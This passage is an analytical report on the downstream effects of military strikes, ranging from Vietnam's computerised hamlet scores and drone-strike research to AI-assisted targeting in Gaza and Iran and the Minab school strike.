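The results do not apply to all bombing in Vietnam. If planners had detailed intelligence about an important target, they would have bombed it regardless of the hamlet's grade, and such strikes do not influence the estimates. About 81% of the hamlets were near the A–B or B–C threshold, so the study provides little evidence about the most dangerous places. Its results are most relevant where an air force increases its strikes faster than its intelligence.

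### How one low grade led to more bombing

A low grade in one quarter made a hamlet more likely to be bombed in the next. The strikes made the hamlet less secure, and advisers recorded this in their answers. The computer then gave the hamlet a lower score, which made further strikes more likely. Going from no strikes to the average level of bombing in a single quarter reduced a hamlet's estimated probability of belonging to the more secure of two groups by 19 percentage points, compared with an overall average probability of 65%. A difference of a few hundredths of a point in a hamlet's score in one quarter could therefore affect how heavily it was bombed until the Americans left.

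This feedback loop differs from the one in the Oakland policing study, where the simulated patrols changed only how much crime the police recorded, because in Vietnam the hamlets themselves became more dangerous. An auditor who compared the falling scores with conditions on the ground would have found them accurate, and a planner could have taken each fall as proof that the hamlet had deserved to be bombed.

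Advisers recorded guerrilla squads, tax collection and schooling along with air strikes, so the tapes of their answers contained evidence of the harm bombing did. That harm becomes visible only when someone compares similar hamlets that were bombed more and less. Gregory Daddis, a historian of the Army's wartime statistics, argues that the main failing was relying on summary figures without carefully studying what they implied about policy. Robert Komer, who had directed the agency that ran the system, wrote in 1970 that the system's full use might have to be left to academics.

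The score affected which hamlets were bombed, but the bombs would have done the same harm to a hamlet if an officer had chosen it from a paper map. Because commanders worked under quotas, the score may have redirected strikes from one hamlet to another more than it increased the total number of strikes. The study also doesn't compare the computed score with the advisers' old letter grades, so it does not show whether bombing by human judgement alone would have gone better or worse.

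### The body count and the crossover point

The United States wanted a stable, non-communist South Vietnam that could survive without large-scale American help. This required insurgent deaths and defections to exceed new recruits, a threshold officials called the crossover point, and to remain higher as American forces withdrew. The earlier example of strikes A and B used the same calculation.

The Army's best-known measure, the body count, covered insurgent deaths but not new recruits. It was also inaccurate, because units exaggerated their figures and counted dead civilians as insurgents. The Army's other favoured measures, such as the ammunition it used and the days its battalions spent on operations, also left out recruits, as did the Air Force's preferred counts of flights and tons of bombs.

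Over the course of the war, recorded insurgent deaths rose near the more heavily bombed hamlets. Judged by the body count, the bombing appeared to be working in the same places where guerrilla squads were becoming more common. Some of the recorded dead were probably civilians, and ground troops who moved in as security worsened may have caused some of the increase.

Pressure for a high count could also lead soldiers to kill civilians. In 1970 the Army's general counsel examined the accusation that the measure encouraged troops to break the rules on when they could open fire, and concluded that it had "a certain inescapable logic".

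### Marines and the Army

The Hamlet Evaluation System covered much more than deaths, but a better measure alone could not change how the Army fought. Dell and Querubin therefore also compared the northernmost military region, which the Marine Corps commanded until March 1970, with the neighbouring region under the Army. The Marines placed small units in villages, trained local militias and built schools and clinics. The Army relied on large search-and-destroy operations and heavy fire.

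Among 302 hamlets within 25 kilometres of the boundary, those on the Marine side had better schooling and health care, fewer insurgent attacks and a smaller armed insurgent presence. Insurgent political organisation was about equally active on both sides. In surveys across a wider area, people in the Marine region were 16 points more likely to say they liked Americans, and they had more confidence in South Vietnamese officials and police.

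Strategy may not explain all of this. Recruits to the two services had similar test scores, and insurgents had attacked both sides of the boundary about equally before the Marines arrived. But Marine officers could spend a year in combat posts while Army officers left theirs after six months, and the Marine side had more roads in colonial times. The comparison also cannot separate the benefits of the schools and clinics from those of using less firepower, or show whether the Marines' approach was better than staying out of the war.

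### Shelling in Chechnya

Russian artillery in Chechnya seems to have had the opposite effect on insurgent attacks. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, studied 159 artillery strikes on populated places between 2000 and 2005. He matched each shelled village with one that had not been shelled at the time but was similar in features such as population, altitude, poverty and earlier insurgent attacks. He counted attacks in the 90 days before and after each strike.

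Attacks fell from an average of 2.11 to 1.50 in the shelled villages and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the others. The shelling therefore appears to have prevented about half an attack per strike, or 24% of the earlier level. The strikes killed at least 265 people. Strikes that killed people did not provoke more attacks than strikes that killed nobody.

Lyall argues that the choice of villages was close to random. Most of the shells came from a base that fired at irregular times to disrupt insurgent movement, a practice called harassment and interdiction that the US Army had also used in Vietnam. Most of the rest came from a base whose soldiers often fired by accident or while drunk. He suggests that shelling can turn residents against insurgents who bring fire on the village but can't protect it, and that the insurgents may then attack less.

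The different lengths of the two studies may explain part of the disagreement, since a 90-day count misses recruits who join later. They can't explain all of it, because Dell and Querubin found worse security within a single quarter. The wars also differed in ways that could matter. In Vietnam, the bombing came from a foreign power that many in the population saw as the successor to French colonial rule, and the average hamlet had strikes in more than a quarter of months. In Chechnya, the insurgents had already lost their main battles by spring 2000, and a local human-rights observer told Lyall that only 500 to 750 active fighters remained by 2005, down from an estimated 10,000 to 12,000.

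The two studies also measured different outcomes. Lyall counted attacks, which can fall because people are afraid, because fighters have left or because support for the insurgency has declined. A village that had no attacks for three months while its residents stopped paying taxes and cooperating with officials would count as a success in his data. The Vietnamese questionnaires covered taxes and local officials as well as attacks, so they could detect that kind of damage.

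## Which downstream effects does automated analysis tend to miss?

Unlike the Vietnam questionnaires, a system that records only targets, weapons and craters captures little of the wider damage. The effects it misses depend mostly on how people respond to a strike, so sorting them by who responds is useful.

| Who reacts | A typical chain of events | Usual delay | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local population | Soldiers kill civilians, residents stop passing on tips, insurgents attack more often | Weeks, or months for recruits | Measured in several wars, with mixed results |
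| The opponent's organisation | A leader dies, the successor cannot control the fighters, attacks increase | Months | Measured, but disputed |
| Possible negotiating partners | A contact dies or loses authority, and talks stop | Days to months | A few cases and one weak comparison |
| Allies and voters at home | Images of the damage spread, and a partner limits its role | Days for the images, months for votes and withdrawals | Mostly testimony and argument |
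| Third states | A neighbour withdraws its consent, arms the other side or joins the war | Hours to years | Individual cases |
| The attacker's own forces | Missiles run short, a tapped phone goes silent, other states copy the practice | Days for a lost source, years for stocks and precedents | Arithmetic and individual cases |

The delays in the top two rows come from statistical studies, and the others are rough estimates.

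### The local population

Residents of a war zone often know who planted a bomb or where fighters sleep. If soldiers kill a neighbour, residents may stop giving the soldiers this information. The soldiers then make fewer arrests, and the insurgents can attack more often. This can happen sooner than the recruitment in the example of strikes A and B, because nobody has to join the insurgency first.

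Condra and Shapiro (2012), in *Who Takes the Blame?*, looked for this effect in Iraq using weekly figures for all 104 districts from February 2004 to February 2009, including 168,730 insurgent attacks on the American-led Coalition and the Iraqi government. Soldiers, like the bombing planners in Vietnam, may use more force where they already expect trouble, so Condra and Shapiro relied on the role of chance in who dies. For example, whether a stray bullet kills someone depends partly on who happens to be walking past. The number of attacks in a district was strongly correlated with the previous week's number (0.95), but the number of civilians the Coalition killed was almost uncorrelated with the number it killed the week before (0.04).

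In a comparison of weeks in districts where attacks had recently been at similar levels and moved in similar directions, each civilian killed by the Coalition was followed by about 0.16 extra attacks per 100,000 residents the next week. The median incident killed two civilians and the average district had about 277,000 residents, so a typical incident led to roughly 0.9 extra attacks that week. The increase lasted between two and five weeks.

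The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Condra and Shapiro also ran a regression on the whole country, with a coefficient about 60 times smaller, which would mean 0.015 extra attacks after the same incident. When insurgents killed civilians, attacks tended to fall, but in the matched comparison this fall could have been due to chance. Condra and Shapiro put it at 3.6 attacks a week in a mid-sized mixed district, though their coefficients imply about 0.4.

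It is also unclear which communities reacted most. The article's abstract reports no reaction to Coalition killings in areas with a mix of Sunnis, Shias and Kurds, but its tables show a reaction there. The effect appeared only in the more urban half of districts.

The pattern of attacks after Coalition forces killed civilians supports the explanation about tips. Shootings and roadside bombs, which residents can warn soldiers about, became more common. Rocket and mortar fire, which crews can launch from far away, became less common. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* examined declassified records of tips to Coalition forces in Iraq and found that residents gave less information after government forces accidentally killed civilians, and more after insurgents killed them.

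In a 2010 working paper comparing Afghanistan and Iraq, Condra, Felter, Iyengar and Shapiro estimated that a typical incident in which international forces killed Afghan civilians led to about six more violent incidents in an average-sized district over the next six weeks. They found no sign of the quick rise in violence that would be expected if civilians gave fewer tips, and attributed the increase to a desire for revenge, which acts more slowly. They found no similar reaction in Iraq, so the short-lived increase that the later article reported there may depend on the method as well as on the war. A planner who applied one country's figure to the other could misjudge both the size and the timing of the reaction.

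Other studies found no backlash. Lyall reported that attacks fell after Russian shelling in Chechnya, and *The Wane of Command* (Rigterink, 2020) found that strikes that killed civilians in Pakistan did not lead to more attacks by militant groups. Software that assumed civilian deaths always cause a backlash, or never do, would therefore be wrong in some wars.

### The opponent's organisation

A system that ranks people by their importance to an armed group will put its leaders near the top. Killing a leader can deprive the group of skill and money, which should reduce attacks. But leaders also restrain their fighters. A leader who has been in a group for years may know that massacres cost it public support, while a young fighter may gain loot or promotion from them. A new leader usually has less authority and has to hide, so fighters can do more of what they like.

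Rigterink tested this on American drone strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2015, comparing 15 strikes that killed the targeted leader with 30 that failed to. The failed strikes usually failed because the leader had left, had not yet arrived or was only wounded. The two sets of strikes were similar in almost every respect Rigterink checked, including the group, the district and the leader's importance. The main exception was the date, because strikes became more likely to kill their target over the years, and the analysis adjusts for that.

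After a miss, a group's attacks did not change noticeably, averaging about seven a month over the next six months. After a hit, they were 48% higher in the second month, 70% higher in the third and 53% higher in the sixth. Estimates for the other months were also positive but could be due to chance, and the effect was no longer detectable beyond the seventh month. A staff that ended its assessment after one month would have found no reliable change.

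Several other changes fit the idea that new leaders had lost control. Groups left more attacks unclaimed, as a leader might do after an attack he had not wanted. They also fought among themselves more often, and small affiliated groups appeared. Attacks on civilian targets rose too, but that category covers nearly every attack in the data, so the increase adds little evidence. Groups also claimed more attacks, which would make equal sense if they wanted revenge or to show that they could still fight.

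The main result depends on which groups count as al-Qaida. Rigterink included attacks by its branches in Iraq, Yemen, North Africa and elsewhere, because leaders in Pakistan tried to direct them and the United States aimed to weaken the whole network. Those branches account for almost all of the roughly 1,850 attacks counted as al-Qaida's. When Rigterink kept only the core organisation and its South Asian branch, with 44 attacks between them, the increase disappeared. For a reader who regards the branches as independent, the study therefore found no effect on the number of attacks.

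*Leadership Matters* (Abrahms and Mierau, 2017) also compared successful and failed attempts to kill leaders, in Afghanistan and Pakistan and in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. In both places, militants shifted their violence from military to civilian targets after a successful attempt. A case study in *Explaining Terrorism* (2015) describes the same process in the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade, a Palestinian group whose junior members turned to attacking civilians when pressure on its leaders weakened their control. Rigterink objects that Abrahms and Mierau had to treat all the groups around the Afghan border as a single group. Since attempts also became more likely to succeed over time, a general trend in violence could explain part of their result.

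In 2016, Johnston and Sarbahi reached a more favourable conclusion about drones, finding that strikes reduced militant violence in Pakistan's tribal areas, on the Afghan border, where almost all the strikes took place. According to Rigterink, they treated the week-to-week timing of strikes as close to random because weather and similar factors determine when drones can fly.

These findings do not necessarily conflict. Johnston and Sarbahi compared weeks with and without strikes, whoever the target was, and their method could detect only short-term changes inside the tribal areas. Rigterink compared strikes that killed a leader with strikes the leader escaped, and counted attacks worldwide for six months. A strike could reduce attacks in a valley for a week, because fighters stay indoors, and still be followed by more attacks elsewhere three months later. A commander's system that covers only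 the valley would record that strike as a success.

The effect of killing a leader may also depend on the leader's rank. *Targeting Quality or Quantity?* (2022) argues that senior leaders hand over daily operations to subordinates for safety. The effect on a group's attacks may therefore differ between killing a senior leader and killing a local commander. Some effects that a target list omits favour the attacker, so a score that ignores reactions to a strike can undervalue it. *Leadership Targeting and Militant Alliance Breakdown* (Blair, Horowitz and Potter, 2022) found that killing a group's leader, especially its founder, makes the group's alliances with other militants more likely to end.

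### Possible negotiating partners

A ceasefire needs someone on the other side who can agree to it and make fighters obey. A strike can remove that person, or leave a successor who is afraid to look weak. If the group splits, the government may have to negotiate with several factions, any of which can break the agreement. Even a leader who wants a ceasefire may not be able to make his fighters comply. Rigterink notes that a Pakistani Taliban leader denied responsibility for attacks that his own men had probably carried out after the group signed a peace agreement.

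In November 2013, an American drone killed Hakimullah Mehsud, a later leader of the Pakistani Taliban, when Pakistan's government was preparing to open talks with the group. According to research that Rigterink cites, his death reportedly set off a debate inside the group over whether civilians were legitimate targets, and its attacks rose sharply. Nobody can know whether the talks would have succeeded if he had lived.

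Rigterink's data also allow a rough comparison of peace agreements after misses and hits, although the study was not designed to explain negotiations. In the six months after a miss, an agreement between the group and the Pakistani government was in force in half of the cases, and a new one started in 3 of 30. In the six months after a hit, an agreement was in force in about a quarter of cases, and a new one started in none of the 15. Differences this large could easily arise by chance in so few cases. The hits also came about two years later on average, and the records of agreements end in March 2013, so some later agreements may be missing. The data are therefore too limited to show whether hits seriously damaged negotiations or did no damage.

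### Allies, voters and third states

A lawful strike may still anger a state or group whose support is needed for a settlement, divide a coalition or lose the cooperation of local people. Summers gives these examples on the defence website War on the Rocks in October 2026 and adds that British targeting doctrine separates the legal question of whether forces could strike from the policy question of whether they should.

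Allied governments react to what their own voters see. Images of a damaged shrine can reach those voters within hours, but a parliament may take months to vote on keeping troops in the war. By then it will be reacting to many events at once, so it is very hard to say how much one strike contributed. Researchers also have much less to count than they do with roadside bombs.

A third state can also withdraw something the campaign relies on. Rigterink recounts that the CIA flew its drones over Pakistan with the government's consent until the government withdrew it in 2013. Pakistani politics may have changed for reasons other than the strikes, so the case mainly shows that an attacker can lose consent it relies on. A third state may also respond with force, as the neighbour did in the fuel depot example.

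### The attacker's own future capacity

Some of the missed effects fall on the force that carries out the strike. Suppose an army has 600 long-range missiles, fires 20 a day and receives 30 new ones a month. It will run out in about a month and will then need 20 months to rebuild its stock. A tool that compares weapons by their time to strike may propose one of these missiles for every target because it is always the fastest choice. If a second crisis breaks out in week five, the army will have none of these missiles left for it. Unlike most effects in this section, this one is easy to calculate from the stock, the rate of supply and what else the army may have to do.

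Intelligence sources are harder to value. If analysts are tapping a commander's phone, killing him ends a source of intelligence. Others then change their habits. In research that Rigterink cites, militant leaders in Pakistan's tribal areas responded to drones by giving up communication devices, avoiding meetings and staying out of contact with their fighters for months. This weakened their control, which the attacker may have wanted, but it presumably also left analysts with fewer calls to intercept. A system that scores people by their calls and messages would have less data on the most careful leaders, so their scores might fall even though they were still dangerous.

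Precedents can take years to have an effect. Rigterink quotes a count of 28 countries besides the United States that acquired armed drones in the decade to 2017. American practice may have made it easier for them to justify buying drones and carrying out strikes, but cheaper technology would have spread anyway, and nobody has separated the two influences.

### What a collateral damage estimate covers

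Military staffs estimate one kind of harm beyond the target. Before a strike, they use a procedure called collateral damage estimation to predict which civilian buildings the weapon might damage and how many civilians it might kill or injure.

The American procedure for estimating collateral damage has five levels. Staff begin by checking that the target is valid and looking for schools, hospitals and other protected sites within range of the weapon's effects. If one is too close, they look for a smaller bomb, a delayed fuse or a different angle of attack that would spare it. At the last level they estimate casualties from the number of people usually in the surrounding buildings by day or by night. If the estimate exceeds a set limit, a more senior commander makes the decision. The procedure does not account for explosions of munitions stored at the target or for people who happen to be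 passing.

Software can speed up many of the steps in estimating civilian harm from a strike and may make them more accurate. But even a perfect estimate covers only the immediate effects of the blast, while Condra and Shapiro's measurements begin with the civilian deaths. An estimate that correctly predicts two deaths still leaves out the tips that residents withhold and the attacks that follow.

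The legal test is limited in a similar way. An attack is unlawful if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Effects such as the collapse of peace talks or the loss of an ally do not fit easily into either side of that comparison. If a strike passes both checks, staff have good grounds for calling it lawful. If the display shows nothing else, they may also assume the checks cover all the consequences.

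### Why these effects stay out of the records

A drone can film a crater, but it cannot detect that a resident has decided against phoning in a tip. In Iraq the Coalition recorded the tips it received, so the decline was visible in principle, but someone had to combine those intelligence records with the operational records where the strike would have appeared. No one records some other effects, such as diplomats' loss of confidence, so there is no data to combine.

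Even where the data exist, a commander can learn very little from one case. Iraqi districts averaged about six attacks per week in the data, and the matched estimate implies seven after a typical incident involving civilian deaths. If attacks came purely at random, the weekly count would still often rise or fall by two or three, so no commander could recognise the extra attack. Rigterink needed 45 strikes over twelve years to estimate an average effect, and the result still depended on which branches of al-Qaida were counted.

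These effects are hard to identify because nobody observes what would have happened without the strike. Researchers found a substitute in missed strikes in Pakistan and stray bullets in Iraq, where chance decided who died. A targeting system normally has no such comparison. A model trained on past strikes and their aftermath may learn that strikes on leaders precede more violence simply because armies attack leaders when violence is rising. It may instead learn that they precede less violence if armies tend to strike just after a peak. Collecting more records of the same kind will not remove either error.

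Finally, the effects have no common unit. A staff can count destroyed launchers and, with some discomfort, compare lives lost now with lives saved later. But to include an ally's trust or damage to a shrine in the same score, someone has to decide how many launchers each is worth, and leaving them out in effect values them at zero.

### A commander in ceasefire talks

Summers describes a hypothetical case in which most of these problems occur together. Intelligence has located a senior enemy commander, responsible for scores of coalition deaths, in a compound in a crowded area. The identification is correct and the expected civilian harm is within legal limits. But the compound is close to a site of great cultural importance, and the commander is in talks with a faction that is exploring a ceasefire through a back channel that took months to set up. A strike would almost certainly end those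 talks and produce images that allied governments would struggle to defend, when domestic support for the war is already weakening. The commander then prepares to leave for an unknown destination.

A system that ranks targets by military importance would put him near the top, and the ranking would be correct by that measure. His departure would raise his rank further if the system prioritises targets that are about to disappear.

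Suppose the target of a strike would cause 30 more deaths if he escaped, a ceasefire would save 400 lives, and the strike would certainly end the ceasefire talks. If the talks have a 5% chance of success, holding fire saves 20 lives on average, so the strike is better because it saves 30. If they have a 10% chance, holding fire saves 40, so the strike is worse. The two options are equal at 7.5%. If the coalition also has a 40% chance of finding him again before he does any harm, letting him go leads to only 18 deaths on average, and the break-even point falls to 4.5%. The right choice therefore depends on small differences in a probability that even the negotiators could only guess.

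The figure of 30 is also doubtful. If attacks rise after a leader's death, as Rigterink's main estimate suggests, the strike might save no lives, and holding fire would be better even if the talks were unlikely to succeed. If killing him broke up an alliance between armed groups, the strike could save many more than 30. The calculation also omits the shrine, the allies and the voters.

Summers concludes that no algorithm can resolve such a decision, and that a person has to weigh values that have no common scale and accept responsibility for the outcome. Software could do the arithmetic above if somebody supplied the weights, and a human commander who strikes without doing it has still given the talks some weight. Summers's conclusion is therefore strongest as a claim about who should set that weight. The case is also invented, so it is not evidence of how often commanders face one like it.

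Secrecy creates a further problem that better modelling would not solve. Perhaps a dozen people know about the back channel, and they have good reason not to enter it into a system with tens of thousands of users. The targeting staff could therefore build a complete and careful case for the strike without learning of the talks. Headquarters could protect the commander for now by restricting strikes on him without giving a reason. But a sudden restriction on a wanted man is itself a clue, and it works only if somebody who knows about the talks also knows that he has become a target.

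## What do the wars in Gaza and Iran show about rapid, computer-aided target selection?

The wars in Gaza and Iran are the best-known recent cases in which armed forces combined target-selection software with very high rates of attack. In both, the attackers have yet to achieve important political aims, and some critics blame the speed of the targeting. That claim is easier to test with an account, for each war, of what the software did, how fast the strikes came, what the governments' aims were and which of them they achieved.

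### Gaza: the Gospel and Lavender

The Gospel suggests buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender scores people. In Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), a former US Navy intelligence officer counts both as decision support because people make the final decisions. Israeli officers and the Israeli military disagree about how much those people actually decided.

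Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call for an April 2024 article. They said that Lavender marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. The army began to rely on its output after staff had checked several hundred names and judged about 90% correct. If that rate held, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were mistakes. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and the main check was whether the person was a man.

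The officers also said that the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior fighter and, in some cases, more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander. In December 2024 The New York Times reported, from its own interviews, that an order from the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians per strike. Commanders set these limits, not the software, but a lenient limit lets staff attack far more of the people on a long list.

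In response to the +972 article, the Israeli military said Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people soldiers may attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently and officers assess the expected civilian harm for each strike. Both accounts could be partly true. A database can produce a score, and a rule requiring independent checks doesn't show how long the checks took. Time-stamped approval logs would show that, but the military has not published any.

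Israel struck targets in Gaza at a far higher rate in 2023 than in earlier wars. By the military's own figures, it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day, compared with 5,000 to 6,000 in the 51-day war of 2014, or roughly 110 a day. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that software helped produce 100 new targets a day during the 2021 fighting, whereas analysts had once found about 50 a year in Gaza. At 100 a day, 35 days would yield only 3,500 targets. Unless the software had become much faster by 2023, most of the 15,000 must have come from older lists or other sources. Looser rules and a much larger war also contributed to the increase.

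Israel's main aims were to destroy Hamas as a military and governing force and to free the hostages. Most surviving hostages came home under ceasefire agreements. In late 2026, a year after the latest ceasefire, a Hamas-run government was still operating and Israel was still killing its security officials, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran rules out talks with US until its seven conditions are met*. Gaza's Health Ministry, part of that government, reported that at least 74,746 Palestinians had been killed. UN agencies generally consider its records reliable.

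### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior American officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Accounts differ on the role of Claude, the language model inside Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says the model suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

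American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. President Trump had made Iran's navy a top priority to stop it from interfering with regional commerce. He also wanted to keep Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons, and in November he was still seeking a "permanent" agreement on this, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran talks*.

Commerce is worse off than before the war. Since the fighting began, Iran has restricted traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil shipments. The strait reopened in June after a ceasefire, according to India TV News' *Iran signals greater control over Strait of Hormuz* (2026). By 12 July, after further attacks on tankers, Trump had declared the ceasefire over. Iran's new supreme leader had vowed to avenge his predecessor's killing, according to The Straits Times' *US seeks free Strait of Hormuz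 access from Iran* (2026).

In early December, oil prices were well over 30% above their pre-war level, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. Kpler, a company that tracks shipping, counted at least 19 ships attacked in or near the strait between 1 and 27 November. Iran's top security official said the strait would stay closed until Washington met seven conditions. The White House maintains that the shipping lanes are safe and open, and Gulf oil exports have partly recovered.

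The war in Iran also harmed states that Iran's enemies had not asked to fight. In *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement*, Srivatsan (2026) lists Iranian missile strikes on infrastructure in the Gulf states and drone attacks that forced Qatar's state energy company to stop producing liquefied gas.

The nuclear aim is also unmet, since Iran insists on keeping its enriched uranium. Trump nevertheless argues that an American blockade of Iranian ports makes a deal unnecessary. US Central Command said in November that the blockade had stopped more than $30 billion of crude oil exports. If that pressure forces Iran to give up the uranium, this assessment of the war will have to change, although the blockade would deserve more of the credit than the first day's strikes.

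### Where the 86 seconds come from

Commentators often say that American officers had 86 seconds per target. This figure is the 86,400 seconds in a day divided by 1,000 targets, and nobody timed the actual reviews. Summers derives it this way in War on the Rocks, from the widely cited count of a thousand strikes in 24 hours. Srivatsan writes that AI generated about 42 targets an hour and calls this rate "documented", but it looks like the same calculation, because 1,000 divided by 24 is 41.7. He also mentions nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, which works out to 48 seconds per strike.

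Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 targets gives the time spent on each only if a single official handled them one after another, never slept and had seen none of them before the war. If 50 teams had worked in parallel, each would have had 72 minutes per target. Officials had also been developing potential targets in Iran for several years, and reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. One official working around the clock for two weeks could have given each of 1,000 targets 20 minutes.

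The 20-second figure for Lavender differs from the others because it comes from an officer describing his own work. It may not be typical of other officers or later months, but it is at least an account of time spent on a review.

The closest equivalent for Iran concerns the preparation of target lists. This could take a staff hours in earlier conflicts, but Maven helped cut much of the work to minutes before the attack on Iran. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* attributes this to Bloomberg, whose sources were people familiar with a Pentagon review. The work included assessing whether each target was consistent with the operation's objectives, a step at which a staff could notice that a strike would harm the wider aim. However, "minutes" is a loose description from unnamed people, and the staff may have spent some of the hours they saved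 on difficult targets.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 182. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a neighbouring naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC).

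The changes to the site were publicly visible. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that the school gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016. Google Earth shows an outdoor play area as early as 2017, and a 2018 image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not possess.

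Analysts recorded the changes to the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main American targeting database, which continued to list the site as an IRGC facility, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. This detail comes from Bloomberg's interviews with unnamed officials. Several other outlets repeat the same interviews, so their articles are not independent confirmation.

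Reports also disagree about how old the data were. NDTV cites a New York Times report that officers used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. But images from 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch, so either the images were older or somebody failed to recognise what they showed. CNN's sources said much of the information on the first targets was more than ten years old.

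President Trump's priorities may have made the problem worse. The New York Times reported that Iran's navy had not historically been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which concentrated more on Iran's missiles and on other countries. Trump's emphasis on the navy therefore meant striking a class of targets that analysts had studied less closely. CNN's sources said that analysts updated mobile and more threatening sites before fixed ones.

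Two accounts of the software's role are hard to reconcile. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays CNN's report that the Pentagon's target-development platform showed alerts about information that needed rechecking, and that commanders who wanted to move quickly set them aside. Bloomberg reported that some staff at Central Command relied on Maven to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and that it did not catch the error. Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared in a different program, or if the staff who trusted Maven never saw them. Only Bloomberg's account describes automation bias, because in CNN's the officers overruled a warning.

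Unnamed sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people, not AI. Palantir, which builds Maven, says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a tool that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The tool has reportedly found some anomalies, which suggests that an automatic check was feasible but doesn't prove that Maven malfunctioned in February. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) points out that nothing in the published reporting establishes that an AI system independently chose the school.

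Before the war, cuts ordered by the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had also shrunk Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten members to one, according to CNN. Officials involved in the Pentagon investigation told Bloomberg that no member of such a team had reviewed the site.

In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, and its charge was recklessness. According to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*, it found that the failure to update the database and verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". The mission also called the school "the intended point of impact". Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* treats that phrase as evidence of intent to strike a civilian target, but it is equally compatible with officers aiming at the building because they believed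 it was military.

The UN fact-finding mission is not a court, and Rona (2026) thinks it could have said more to make its case convincing (*Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*). The White House dismissed the mission's report. The Pentagon's own report was nearly complete by October, but officials planned to hold it back until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

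The data were therefore almost certainly out of date, and there is good evidence that people failed to update and check them. Unnamed officials also allege that staff trusted Maven too much, and their allegation is specific and plausible. In every version of events, the advice was factually wrong, as when an army mistakes a dairy for a fuel depot. A better record of the site would have prevented the strike, so Minab is weak evidence about advice that is correct but too narrow. It does show that a factual error at the tactical level can have strategic effects, since the strike led to a war-crimes finding and months of pressure from Congress.

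### Did fast targeting cause strategic failure?

Srivatsan, a retired Indian naval commander, argues that planning software rated an Iranian closure of Hormuz as improbable because Iran's past behaviour suggested that it would fight through allied militias and avoid choking off Gulf trade. In his account, planners build their assumptions about the enemy into such software, which also learns from data that reflect those assumptions. It may still generate unlikely scenarios, but it gives them low confidence scores, and they end up in annexes that busy commanders don't read. Each time a commander accepts the expected answer, the assumptions become more entrenched.

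The mechanism is plausible, but Srivatsan quotes no output from any American or Israeli planning system, so his claims about what the software predicted remain assertions. His account also fits badly with Trump's decision to make the Iranian navy a top priority. If Trump did this to protect commerce, he must have had some idea that Iran might attack shipping. Washington may still have underestimated how much Iran could do with mines and drones after losing ships, but a staff can misjudge an opponent in this way with or without software.

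The wars' aims may have been unachievable however quickly targets were selected. Bombing can kill fighters and officials, but Hamas can keep governing with relatively few people as long as nobody replaces it. In Iran, air strikes can destroy buildings, but an agreement on uranium still has to be negotiated. If no list of targets could have achieved these aims, selecting them more slowly would also have failed, though perhaps with fewer civilian deaths.

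The haste started with a decision by political leaders. The Trump administration ordered an overwhelming assault in the last days of February, and officials told Bloomberg that this order left less time to finalise targets. Targeting software may still have made the order feasible. If Central Command had needed another month to prepare 1,000 targets, the White House might have waited or settled for a smaller attack, but no published evidence shows that it considered either option.

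Much of the economic damage resulted from Iran's own decisions. Iran restricted shipping from the beginning of the conflict, before weeks of rapid strikes could have a cumulative effect. That timing suggests Iran was responding to the war itself rather than to the pace of the strikes, and it could have done the same after 100 strikes instead of 1,000.

The war in Venezuela also counts against a simple link between the software and failure. American forces used Maven and Claude there too, according to Georgia Tech, and Trump says the United States won "in one day". Even if he exaggerates, forces using the same tools got a very different result against a different opponent. But comparing two such unequal wars can't show how much the software contributed to either.

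Speed can also bring military gains. Suppose a mobile missile launcher stays four hours in each place, and a drone finds it at a random moment during its stay. If a staff needs three hours to approve and carry out a strike, there is a 25% chance that the launcher will still be there. If the staff needs half an hour, the chance is about 88%. Faster targeting can therefore save lives, including those of civilians, by destroying launchers before they fire at cities.

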